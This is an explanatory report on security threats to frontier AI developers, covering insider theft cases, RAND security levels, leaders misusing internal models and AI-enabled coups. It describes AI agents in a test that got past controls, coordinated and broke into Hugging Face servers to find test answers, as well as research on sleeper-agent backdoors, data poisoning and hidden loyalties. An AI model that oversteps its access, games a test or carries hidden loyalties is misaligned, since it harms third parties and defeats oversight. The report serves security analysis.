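# Internal and external threats to frontier AI developers: which should come first

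## What frontier AI developers protect, and which threats are internal

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models cost a great deal to make but little to copy, and some of what they can do, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software, would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Security specialists distinguish between internal and external threats to these companies. Internally, employees and executives can steal or misuse what they work with, and the AI systems can act against their instructions. Externally, foreign intelligence services, criminal hackers and competitors can try to take the technology, and a competitor can also do damage by building a more capable model first. People disagree about which kind of threat a developer should deal with first, partly because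 they disagree about what the company has to lose and which threats count as internal.

### What there is to protect

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND that gave later work much of its vocabulary, concentrated on weights because they are the product of the company's spending on computing power, data and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for training. The thief still needs the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training, but may be able to infer it from the weights. Running the model also takes computing power, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent for about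 750 words. The stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions and monitoring. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which helps the defender somewhat, because a company can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers.

Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how for training better models, have no such bulk. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term to include new model designs, cheap techniques for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it more efficiently. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to write down, while others could be explained in a conversation at a party. They are also very valuable. The study cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model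 performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold each year.

Anyone with the computers to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen insight, such as a new training method, is useful only to someone who also has chips, data and engineers, but that person can apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A spy who obtained this technique before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model he trained afterwards.

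Developers also hold models that the public cannot use. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before release and with fewer restrictions. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026, and that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months. Companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards that make public models refuse dangerous requests. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on these companies' security, mentions another kind, "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour. An internal model may therefore be more capable or less restrained than any model on sale, and it often has access to code, training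 systems and security controls that customers' models cannot reach.

Developers also protect customer data, such as private questions, contracts, medical notes and clients' source code. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, make this data harder to protect. Meserole (2026), the head of an industry body, warned the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* about agents that have access to private data, are exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page may get such an agent to send the data out.

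The last category is third parties, people and organisations that may have no dealings with the developer. Delaney and colleagues list biological weapons development and large cyberattacks among the harms that people inside a company could cause with an internal model. Third parties are not an asset of the developer, and a company that counted only its own losses would have little reason to spend money protecting them.

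### Three questions about any threat

An internal threat comes from people or AI systems to which the developer has given access. An external threat comes from people or organisations to which the developer has given no privileged access. This includes rivals, even if they break no law and never touch the developer's computers.

The word "privileged" matters because many outsiders have some access. Anyone can open a customer account, and a competitor can use one for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This can copy abilities without access to the weights, but the competitor is still an external threat. An insider is a person with authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or information, so contractors and suppliers' engineers can be insiders. AI models can also be internal threats, although they are not people. The European Union's Code of Practice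 for general-purpose AI goes further and counts models that copy themselves out of the company or commit sabotage among the "insider threats" that developers must guard against, as Delaney and colleagues point out.

Whether a threat is internal or external depends on who acts and what access the developer had given that actor. Who suffers the harm is not part of the definitions, but it affects who has a reason to prevent the event. Insiders often harm people outside the developer, and vice versa. The table shows the actor, their access and who is harmed in five invented cases.

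| Invented case | Who acts | Access the developer gave | Who suffers | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A support engineer, out of curiosity, reads a celebrity's conversations with a chatbot | An employee | An account for repairing faults, which opens customer records | The customer | Internal |
| A researcher photographs notes on a training method for a foreign intelligence officer who pays him | An employee and a state | To the researcher, the whole project; to the state, nothing | The developer, and perhaps its country | Both |
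| A hacker buys an employee's password and copies source code | An outsider | None to the hacker, a good deal to the password's owner | The developer | External |
| An AI agent, asked to gather data for a research task, breaks into another company's server to get a file | An AI system | Computing power, software tools and a network connection | The other company | Internal |
| A chief executive orders an unrestricted model with the logs switched off and uses it to look for ways to discredit a legislator | The head of the developer | Whatever he orders | The legislator and the public | Internal, with difficulty |

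The curious engineer fits easily on the internal side of the two-way division, even though her victim is an outsider. She abused her access, and the remedy is to narrow it or to check how employees use it.

An attack using a stolen password is correctly labelled external, because the developer never gave the hacker access, but the label is a poor guide to defence. The company's computers cannot distinguish the hacker from the employee until the hacker does something unusual. RAND observed that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders or take over their devices. A developer that limits what any single account can copy protects itself against both dishonest employees and hackers, without having to predict which it will face.

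An agent that attacks another company is harder to handle. The threat originates inside the developer, as it does with a dishonest employee, but the usual deterrents for employees (contracts, dismissal, prosecution) would not obviously deter software. Delaney and colleagues assess both people and models by means, motive and opportunity, but they ask for different evidence. They judge a person's motive from security vetting and records of past violations, and a model's from tests that stage an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave and from studies of its inner workings. A security programme designed to keep secrets in can also work perfectly while an agent does harm outside, and the company it harms will rightly call the event an external attack.

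The researcher in a foreign state's pay is a recruited insider, meaning an insider who acts for an outside party such as a foreign state or a competitor. This case could reasonably be called internal or external, because an officer with no access initiated the theft and a researcher with extensive access carried it out. Delaney and colleagues, who study internal models, exclude outside attackers unless they collude with insiders, and so count this case as internal. An intelligence service would probably count it as foreign espionage. The choice affects any argument about priorities, because including recruited insiders in either category makes that category look more dangerous. It seems better to treat them as a separate group and to state whether each figure includes them.

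The division works worst for the chief executive. It separates the developer, which gives access, from the person who receives it, and the chief executive is nearly both. He has authority over the people who would review his logs, and he may not have broken any company rules, because he wrote them. Whether he is a threat depends less on his access than on his legitimacy, meaning whether his power is lawful, justified to those it affects and open to challenge. He could also have a secret loyalty trained into a model, which is a hidden disposition to serve the interests of a particular person or group. This would require no leaked password or stolen file, and customers and perhaps governments would then use the model without knowing whom it favoured.

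### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most discussion of a developer's security uses a scale from RAND's 2024 study. It sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes the protection a system needs against such attacks. The resources below follow the definitions reprinted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. The measures are a small selection from RAND's lists, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

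| Category | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Level, with some of its measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: multifactor authentication, commercial security products |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers who look for easy targets | SL2: weights on servers only, never on laptops; outside reviews of security |
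| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| OC4 | A hundred people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, the resources of a state | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for employees, four layers |
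| OC5 | A thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5: complete isolation of stored weights from outside networks, eight layers |

RAND claims less for its higher security levels. It defines SL1 as a system that can likely thwart amateurs, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations of the leading states. In 2024 it judged SL5 not yet achievable. The experts it interviewed agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state.

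In a press release issued with the study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur might have a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the software on which a model runs, while the most capable state would have a more than 80 percent chance. These figures are rounded expert judgements about a single attempt against an average technology company with SL1 defences, so they do not describe any particular frontier developer. Success means a useful step towards the weights, and further steps may remain. Repeated attempts also raise the odds. If each attempt had an independent 20 percent chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. RAND makes the same general point without the arithmetic. It matters for OC4 operations because, by RAND's definition, the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred of them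 in a year.

RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. RAND's scale first includes them at OC3, alongside crime syndicates and terrorists, because robust defence against all these actors takes a comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap. An employee who steals weights on his own account therefore falls under OC3, but one whom a foreign service has bribed or planted may be part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. Because the scale grades attackers by resources, a company that reports "SL3" does not reveal whether its remaining weakness lies with its staff or with outsiders. The scale omits AI agents that attack third parties and executives who misuse models they are entitled to use, because RAND limited the study to the theft of weights.

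Several groups have since used or altered the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* splits it into one set of levels for weights (WSL1 to WSL5) and another for insights (ISL1 to ISL5). A company that thought its weights were the likelier target might reasonably aim for WSL4 and ISL2. The change moves attention towards people, since most of the six attack methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add for insights involve watching or talking to someone, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder or drawing information out of a former employee. The experts at their workshop consistently named human intelligence, which covers bribery, planted job candidates and careless conversation, as the most serious class of threat. That is the judgement of twenty people, half of whom took part remotely and in their own time, so it is better evidence of what specialists worry about than of how often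 such incidents happen.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drafted with input from frontier laboratories and government partners, turns the highest security level into detailed requirements that build on NIST SP 800-53, a widely used American catalogue of security controls. *AI Integrity* (2026) extends the levels from theft to tampering, so that SL4 and SL5 would also cover protection against hidden instructions and secret loyalties in a model. This brings the scale closer to the case of the chief executive, though its levels still refer to the capacities of foreign intelligence services. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier developers at roughly SL3, but this is one commentator's estimate and is not based on an audit.

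The categories may also be going out of date. They classify attackers by people, time and money, and AI models that can do skilled hacking change what a given budget can achieve. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme to reach the top level, the 2024 study's lead author, Nevo, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with modest resources. A lone professional with $10,000 and a strong model may by now be able to do some of what RAND expected of a team of ten. RAND had warned that its estimates described the feasibility of attacks at the time and might change substantially.

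### One budget for both

A developer cannot simply adopt the highest level of security against everyone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect companies to notice the constraints at ISL3, and expect ISL4 and ISL5 to reshape how an organisation works. Their measures for ISL4 include strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and compulsory holidays during which irregularities may come to light. Those for ISL5 include living quarters on site. Researchers who need to combine ideas from several projects would be confined to one. The experts they consulted largely agreed that such measures are effective and burdensome, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden. RAND found the same disagreement in 2024 over how many people should have access to the weights. Some experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called such a large reduction unnecessary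 or unworkable.

Strict security measures take money and staff time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that market forces do not adequately reward a company for security at the level that national defence would require. An engineer who is isolating a data centre cannot build a system to monitor agents at the same time. Meserole notes that tighter limits on what an agent may do make it safer but less capable. Leaders can press only a few difficult changes on an organisation at once. Almost every strict measure also slows development, which matters in a race, where companies or states fear that a rival will reach more capable AI first. A developer that sees the rival as the main danger will count each month of delay as a loss of security, while one that worries more about its own models or executives may think the delay worthwhile.

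Expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, is in principle a common measure for these dangers, but neither number is well known for most of them. The result also depends on whose harm is counted. A developer that counts only its own losses will assign a high expected loss to the stolen training method and a much lower one to the agent's attack on another company, perhaps no more than the cost of the likely lawsuit.

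Limiting copying, keeping good logs and giving few people access protect against both a dishonest employee and a hacker using that employee's password, so a developer can pay for these measures without deciding which of the two it fears more. It has to set priorities for the rest of its security budget, because other measures address only one kind of threat. For example, radio shielding around an office helps stop a foreign service from listening through the windows, and a board committee can check whether the chief executive is misusing internal models.

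## Theft and misuse by employees and leaders

People inside a frontier developer can steal its secrets, use its unreleased models to harm others or, if they run the company, use its AI to gain power illegitimately. The public knows far more about theft than about the other two dangers, because several theft cases have gone to court.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Investigators believe he installed the recorder on about 28 September. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*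 (2026), cameras had filmed him near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

The complaint also describes how Alfozan allegedly prepared, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. Investigators say he used an internal tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' whereabouts. They also found questions about building and hiding recorders in a chatbot account linked to his spouse. On 5 October a camera filmed him checking behind the television, and later that day security staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building.

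A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October for intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* notes that the indictment does not include theft of trade secrets or economic espionage. Any role for a foreign state is therefore only a suspicion, though prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative, and that he held a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government, or both.

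In November prosecutors said they had found more than 160 hours of audio on Alfozan's computer, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays the Financial Times. He had also searched for details of OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry, whose minister he knew. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* reports that he had sorted the recordings by date, renamed them by content and uploaded at least some to a file-sharing service. The OpenAI recordings ran throughout September, which suggests he had been listening for weeks before anyone noticed.

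Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. In mid-November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, but a week later one prosecutor told the court that Alfozan's computer held trade-secret material. Judge Alex Tse, who had kept him in custody in October, then ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Tse remarked that the court was not, at that stage, dealing with a "spy story", as reported in The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The trial is scheduled for 20 January. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors have since asked a judge to return Alfozan to custody.

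If the recordings are as the prosecutors describe them, curiosity is a poor explanation for so much careful filing. The Saudi contacts are weaker evidence than they seem, because Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and had hosted a round table that the minister attended, so he would have known officials whether or not he spied for them. The evidence that he took secrets is fairly strong, but the evidence that anyone recruited him is still circumstantial.

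OpenAI said it saw no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. A recorder in that room would have picked up discussion of plans, partnerships and perhaps research results, and protections designed for terabytes of weights would not have stopped it.

### Linwei Ding and the missing spymaster

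Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019. The indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. According to the original indictment, from 2024, Ding got around the company's monitoring by pasting text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

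Meanwhile, he joined investor meetings for Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and then founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, an intern used his badge at Google to make it look as though he was at work. According to a Zhisuan document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

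In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that no rational jury could have found beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, above the standard range of zero to six months, for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

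Some later accounts do not reflect the August ruling. An October Wall Street Journal article, carried by Mint, still describes Ding as convicted of stealing the material and giving it to China.

The order of events suggests that nobody sent Ding. He began uploading on 21 May 2022, and the first known talks about a post at the start-up took place around June. He later applied to a Chinese government programme that attracts technical talent, which shows that he hoped for the state's support, not that he was working on its instructions. Google's loss was the same either way, but the difference matters a good deal to a security team because there was no handler to detect, no payment to trace, and no approach that a loyal employee might have reported.

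### When a rival may be behind it

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) sets out the allegations. Li sold about $7 million of company shares and resigned three days later. According to xAI, he then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets about its Grok model and tried to hide the evidence. These are one side's unproven claims in a civil suit. Even if Li meant to take the material to OpenAI, that would not show that OpenAI asked for it. An engineer may copy files because he thinks they will help him in his next job, without his new employer ever learning of them.

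OpenAI made a more direct accusation against another company in November 2026. According to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026), OpenAI told a court that a former Apple employee had worked at OpenAI for six months and sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his own phone numbers. It said he then returned to Apple and presented OpenAI's projects to Apple executives at their request. If OpenAI can prove that he gave the executives this information at their request, Apple's role will be much clearer than that of the outside party in Li's case. But the filing responds to a lawsuit that Apple brought in July, and both companies have an interest in describing ordinary movement between jobs as theft.

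Prosecutors have proved a foreign state's involvement in an older case at Twitter. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. According to prosecutors, he took hundreds of thousands of dollars in exchange for private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom. A second former employee, Ali Alzabarah, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him, and prosecutors in the Alfozan case cited his departure when they argued that Alfozan might flee. Saudi Arabia wanted user data, which an AI developer might neglect to protect if it is preoccupied with securing its model weights.

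The cases at AI companies differ from the scenarios these companies teach their staff to expect. The Wall Street Journal describes training at OpenAI in which a spy befriends an employee at a playground, or a foreign service sends a succession of attractive strangers to a diplomat's hotel room. Such training helps an honest employee recognise an approach, but it would not have stopped Ding, who apparently started on his own initiative, or stop an engineer who copies files before leaving for a better job.

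Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells tools for detecting insiders, told the same reporters that firms tend to check who someone is and then trust what they do afterwards. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but Ding's record supports it, since he had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying. Another consultant, Randy Watt, said that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there", but offered no data for this figure.

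### How often insiders are responsible

A list of court cases cannot show how common insider theft is, because it leaves out everyone who was not caught. Two other fields have better records, but those records suggest different conclusions.

In the 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* by Verizon, an American telecommunications company, insiders were involved in 35 percent of 10,626 confirmed breaches at organisations of many kinds, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Verizon attributed 73 percent of those insider breaches to mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong address. Everything else insiders did, including deliberate theft, accounted for about 9 percent of all breaches (0.35 × 0.27). Part of the rise in insider breaches came from new data contributors that receive the breach reports companies must file by law, so a change in reporting can move the insider share considerably.

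The 9 percent figure is probably too low for an AI company. Verizon counts breaches without weighting them by value, and most of the victims it counts are ordinary organisations whose data criminals can sell in bulk. Few hold anything worth a year of work by a foreign intelligence service. Outside attacks are also easier to notice, since an extortionist has to announce himself, whereas an employee who reads files he is allowed to read may leave no sign of a breach. However, frontier developers are also attractive to the world's best hackers, which may raise the number of outside attacks at least as much.

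In nuclear security, by contrast, the political scientists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan found that insiders had carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances were known (*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, 2014). One of these insiders, an engineer at a Russian plant, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, in amounts so small that the losses fell within the plant's accepted margin of error. Bunn and Sagan also warn managers against assuming that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations, or that background checks will find the culprits.

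The nuclear record covers only about twenty known seizures and thefts, from guarded, fenced sites where an outsider has to be physically present to steal anything. A hacker on another continent can try to copy model weights, so outsiders should account for a larger share of thefts from AI companies than from nuclear plants. The comparison fits better as a developer improves its defences against hackers. If a developer isolated its weights as completely as RAND's highest security level requires, most of the remaining ways to steal them would involve its staff.

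A developer should not use either figure as a percentage for dividing its security budget. But it could learn from the Russian theft that an alarm triggered only by large transfers would miss an employee who takes a little every week.

### Unreleased models in the hands of staff

Theft usually takes time to cause harm. Ding needed investors, engineers and a data centre before he could produce anything with Google's secrets, and he was still raising money more than a year after he started copying them. An employee who misuses a model already has the model, the computers and often the expertise, so he can start trying to break into a company's network immediately.

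Safeguards at release are meant to stop customers from doing this. The model itself refuses dangerous requests, separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs, and the developer can watch accounts for suspicious patterns and close them. An employee with a "helpful-only" version may face none of these safeguards. He may also be able to train the model further, run many copies at once, or work in a test environment where dangerous requests are routine and attract no attention. If the model is new, software companies may not yet have fixed the flaws it can find.

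The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each employee with access has a one in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing the model in a given year. With 1,000 such employees, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10 percent a year. With 30, it is about 0.3 percent. The true rate is unknown and employees' decisions are not independent, but even a tiny proportion of bad employees can be a serious problem when many people have access.

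No widely reported case shows an employee using an unreleased frontier model to attack someone. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that discovered such misuse would have strong commercial reasons to deal with it quietly, and one that kept poor records of internal use might not discover it at all. Asking a model to draft a harmful protocol would also leave much less evidence than hiding a recording device.

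The nearest public example involves a released model, xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the instructions Grok receives before each conversation. The effect was so obvious that users noticed within hours. Someone who had made a subtler change, or used the model privately, could have continued for much longer.

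In a more serious case, from biological research, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial, and a later review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an employee trusted for years used dangerous material that he could access through his job. Such people are evidently very rare, but a developer whose internal models can help with biological weapons should still plan for the possibility of employing one.

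To limit misuse by staff, a developer can keep refusals and classifiers switched on for them by default, give exemptions to named people for particular projects, and have someone other than the user review the logs. Each measure takes some of researchers' time. All of them require someone with the authority to say no to the user, and it is doubtful that anyone has that authority over a chief executive.

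### Leaders who use the company's AI to gain power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes the main argument about leaders. It starts from the observation that nobody has been able to seize a country alone. A usurper needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and either can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Established rulers have always had to worry about such refusals in their own armies too.

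Advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader who controls the systems no longer needs the people. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which this could happen:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** The head of a government, an army or a company replaces staff with AI systems that obey him alone. He does not have to persuade anyone, and nobody is left to refuse or to leak the plan.
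- **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of a developer train a hidden allegiance into a model that appears neutral. Armies, ministries and companies adopt it because it passes their tests. If the model then helps to build its successors, it can pass the allegiance on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control models far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning, persuasion or weapons design. They use these abilities to gain power before others can catch up.

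From there, the paper describes several routes to control of a state. Armed forces that depend on compromised AI could turn against the government. A group could build its own military strength, or a leader already in office could gradually dismantle the limits on their power. The three mechanisms, which include secret loyalties and exclusive access, reinforce one another, but the argument does not need all of them. Exclusive access could still be a threat if secret loyalties proved unworkable.

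A usurper could rely on an openly loyal AI workforce only if AI could replace most of the people whose consent the usurper needs. Replacing office workers is becoming easier to imagine, but replacing soldiers and police would require a great many machines, which someone would have to manufacture and a government would have to buy. Open loyalty is therefore more of a danger from heads of state than from heads of AI companies. A chief executive has no army, and an army would have strong reason not to buy robots openly loyal to him.

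AI could free a leader from depending on other people much more easily within the company than outside it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave in support of him. The threat worked because OpenAI could not function without them. If AI systems did most of the research, a leader would no longer need such support, and staff who opposed him would lose their strongest means of resistance.

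Developers can train models to refuse to help with misuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, instructs them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This training is a real obstacle for a customer or a junior employee, but a weaker one for a leader, who can order a version that doesn't refuse, as companies already do for testing. The leader would still need engineers to carry out the order, and they might ask why.

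Secret loyalty avoids that difficulty if only a few people have to know. Experiments have tested parts of the idea. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. One person with access to the training data might therefore be able to plant such a trigger without a large team's help.

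These results show that hidden behaviour can be easy to plant and hard to remove, but not that anyone can train a model to serve someone secretly and competently. The planted documents only made the models produce gibberish, and the code-writing models responded to a fixed cue. A secretly loyal model would have to recognise that person's interests in situations nobody had foreseen, act on them over months, and avoid detection by millions of users. Training a model to do this broadly enough to be useful would also give testers more chances to notice it.

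In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it without telling them what it was. The three teams that succeeded had the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only converse with the model, as a customer can. This result is encouraging for audits in general but discouraging for audits of leaders, because the head of a company decides how much access an auditor gets and could withhold the weights and training data that allowed the three teams to succeed.

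Grok is a mild, apparently accidental example of a model favouring its developer's leader. In July 2025 users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. xAI said the model had inferred whose views to look up from the fact that xAI made it, and the company changed the model's instructions. Nobody has shown that anyone intended this, and a deliberate designer would have hidden the searches, which users could see.

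Exclusive access needs the least new technology of these mechanisms, because developers already use models internally before release. How much power it confers depends on the length of the lead. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, which would be a very short time to overturn a government, and rival developers had strong models of their own. A year's lead while AI was speeding up its own development would confer more power. Secrecy would increase the danger, since outsiders cannot respond to a capability they do not know about.

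Protecting a model from theft can conflict with preventing its misuse by leaders. Limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people, as some of RAND's experts advised, would leave fewer employees to bribe and fewer accounts to hijack. But fewer people could then see what the chief executive was doing with the model, and the chief executive would probably have chosen them. A developer can reduce this conflict by separating permission to copy a model from permission to inspect how others use it. A small group would handle the weights, and a larger, more independent group would read the usage logs.

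There are no past cases from which to calculate the probability of an AI-enabled coup, so any figure is a judgement about how far and fast AI will advance and how institutions will respond. The argument seems sound about what would become possible if AI could replace most human workers, but it is weaker about what the leaders of today's companies could do with today's models. Even if the probability is low, the possible harm is so large and so hard to reverse that the expected loss could exceed that from a stolen training method.

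### Why the company's own security team cannot guard against its leader

OpenAI's security staff looked into Alfozan because he kept appearing near a room that he wasn't authorised to use. The head of a company is entitled to enter every room, and he can read any file, order any model and say that the project is confidential. Software that looks for unusual behaviour would have little to detect, because unusual requests are a normal part of his job.

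An analyst might still notice signs of misuse by the chief executive. Her report would go to the head of security, who reports to the chief executive or to someone he appointed. The chief executive can narrow the investigation, move her to other work, cut the team's budget or dismiss her. AI companies have dismissed safety researchers before, in disputes that the two sides described very differently. If she expects any of this, she may decide that the logs are ambiguous and not pursue them, so he would not have to act at all.

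More spending on the same team does not solve the problem, and could make it worse. Tools that record employees' messages and movements help catch thieves, but they also help a leader find out who has been speaking to the board or a regulator. A check on the leader has to come from people whose pay, access and jobs he does not control. They need to be able to inspect training data, weights and internal use of models without his permission. A board committee can do part of this if its members are willing to use their powers and have their own technical staff. If the chief executive also controls the board, the check has to come from outside the company.

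## AI systems that act outside their instructions

Developers also give their own AI models accounts, computing power and software tools to work as agents inside the company. In 2026, some of these agents broke into the computers of organisations that nobody had chosen as targets. Before then, the evidence that models might behave this way came mainly from experiments.

### The Hugging Face break-in

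Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and had tried to keep the models off the internet. The agents got past its controls and searched Hugging Face for answers to the test.

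Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices preparing METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and reached limited internal data. The agents also used a customer's account at a second company, and an application that another customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform.

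Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, told law enforcement, and published a disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on the company's own network. The following day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its findings publicly on 21 July.

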